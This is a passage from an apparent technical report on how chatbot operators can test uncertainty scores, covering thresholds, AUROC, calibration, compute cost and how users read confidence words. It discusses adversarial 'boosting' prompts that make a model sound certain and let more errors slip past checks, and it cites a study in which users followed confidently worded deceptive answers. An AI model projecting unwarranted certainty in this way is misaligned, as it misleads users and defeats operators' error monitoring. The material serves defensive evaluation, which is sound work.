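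Telling a model to disregard earlier turns differs from scoring outside the conversation, because the turns stay in the prompt. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examines this kind of reset after false context. No published test seems to compare scoring inside and outside the conversation for ordinary factual errors under a boosting prompt while measuring both ranking and calibration.

### A test plan for operators

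An operator should first test the scores on questions from its own users, because standard test sets cover only a small part of what people ask. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan et al., 2025) reviewed 40 papers on uncertainty methods for language models and 22 test sets that appeared in at least two of them. Seventeen contained question answering or common-sense reasoning, and 15 were multiple choice. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, only 6.3% of queries were factual questions. None of the 22 test sets covered decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

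The test itself could go as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and set some aside for choosing prompts and thresholds.
2. Write altered versions of the rest. Include typos, unrelated chat history, useful hints, users who dispute right answers and users who correct wrong ones. Add instructions to sound certain and documents that claim certainty. As a control, add a harmless instruction of similar length, such as a request to be polite.
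3. Check that each altered question still has the same correct answer. Test typos that change a drug name or a dose separately, because there the chatbot should become less certain.
4. Run the original and altered versions through the complete chatbot, with its usual system prompt and live threshold. Don't adjust the threshold between versions.
5. For each version, record accuracy, refusals, AUROC or PRR, and ECE if the score is meant as a probability. Count how many wrong answers the threshold catches and how many right answers it flags.

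If the threshold catches fewer errors but AUROC holds steady, the scores have probably shifted, and recalibration might help if the chatbot can recognise the affected queries. If AUROC falls, no new threshold will fully restore performance, and the operator has to use a different score or remove the text that causes the problem. If only accuracy falls, the score may be working as before while more errors get through.

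Losses compound when accuracy falls and the threshold also catches a smaller share of the errors. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 1,000 ordinary questions and gets 900 right. Its threshold flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, so the chatbot accepts 840 answers, of which 30 (3.6%) are wrong. With boosting text, the chatbot gets 800 right, and the threshold flags 40 of the 200 wrong answers and 40 of the right ones. The chatbot now accepts 920 answers, of which 160 (17.4%) are wrong.

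The number of wrong answers determines how precise the test is. If a threshold catches 80 of 100 errors, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 72% to 88%. A model with 95% accuracy makes only about 50 errors on 1,000 questions, which widens the interval to roughly 69% to 91%. Operators of accurate models therefore need more questions, or harder ones, for the same precision.

A single adversarial prompt can't represent what an attacker might choose, so the operator should also try many prompts on the questions it set aside, then measure the effect of the most harmful ones on the remaining questions. For conversations, it should report the results separately for each turn.

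### Access and cost

A chatbot's operator can use only the scores that their access to the model supports, however robust the others are. Of the four scores whose thresholds carried over best, only the two versions of Eccentricity work with text alone. MTCal, the network trained on conversations, needs the model's activations. Scoring an existing answer against a cleaned-up question requires an interface that returns probabilities for text the operator supplies, not just for text the model generates.

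Scoring uncertainty from several sampled answers takes more computation than scoring it from one. Bakman and colleagues drew five samples for each method that needed them. Five answers form ten pairs, so checking each pair for entailment in both directions takes up to 20 comparisons per query.

To save money, an operator could start with a confidence score that takes little compute and draw samples only when that score is low. But if a boosting prompt raises the score, the chatbot never draws the samples needed for the more robust agreement score. Also drawing samples for a random share of the confident answers would at least reveal such failures.

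Long answers take much more computation to score, because a chatbot may make 20 claims in one answer and a single score doesn't show which of them is wrong. Bakman and colleagues split long answers into claims. In their best approach, they generated five new questions for each claim, had the model answer them, and averaged the resulting scores. They counted a question as highly uncertain if the new answer disagreed with the claim.

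An answer with 20 claims would need 100 questions and 100 new answers, or 500 answers if the score used five samples per question. Even so, PRR was noticeably lower than on short trivia questions. Since the new questions leave out the original prompt, this approach might also reduce the influence of boosting text, but the team tested it only on unaltered queries.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOCAL, a score that takes less compute. It uses phrases such as "almost certain" in a single answer, giving each a number learned from answers labelled right or wrong. In five of six comparisons, it ranked answers better than two other scores that need only one answer. On GSM-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, its AUROC for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 0.715, compared with 0.567 for the better of the two. However, VOCAL depends on the model expressing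 doubt in words, which a boosting prompt forbids.

### How users read stated confidence

A chatbot that expresses its confidence in words has a further problem, because people and models may use the same words differently. Duan and colleagues compared the values people gave to phrases such as "very likely" with the values that best fitted GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions. People took "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the fitted value for GPT-4o was 36%. For "almost certain", the values were 92% and 68%.

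The exact numbers for GPT-4o are doubtful. Its fitted value for "likely" was 0, which almost certainly doesn't mean that every answer with that word was wrong. Several unrelated phrases also share the same value, which suggests that the fit had few examples to separate them. The comparison is still a good reason not to show users a model's own phrases as if they had their everyday meaning. An operator could instead choose the wording based on how often answers with similar scores were right.

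Even accurate percentages may not be enough to help people make decisions. Devic and colleagues found few studies of whether language models' uncertainty scores do this. They cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that people performed better with uncalibrated advice from a machine than with calibrated advice. That result comes from other kinds of models, and a chatbot's explanations could change how people use a number.

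Devic and colleagues recommend comparing people who get advice with an uncertainty estimate, people who get advice without one, and people who get no advice. An operator could run this comparison with both ordinary and boosted answers. Confident delivery seems to influence readers. When Asad and colleagues showed participants pairs of deceptive answers, the participants were more inclined to follow the answer with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.
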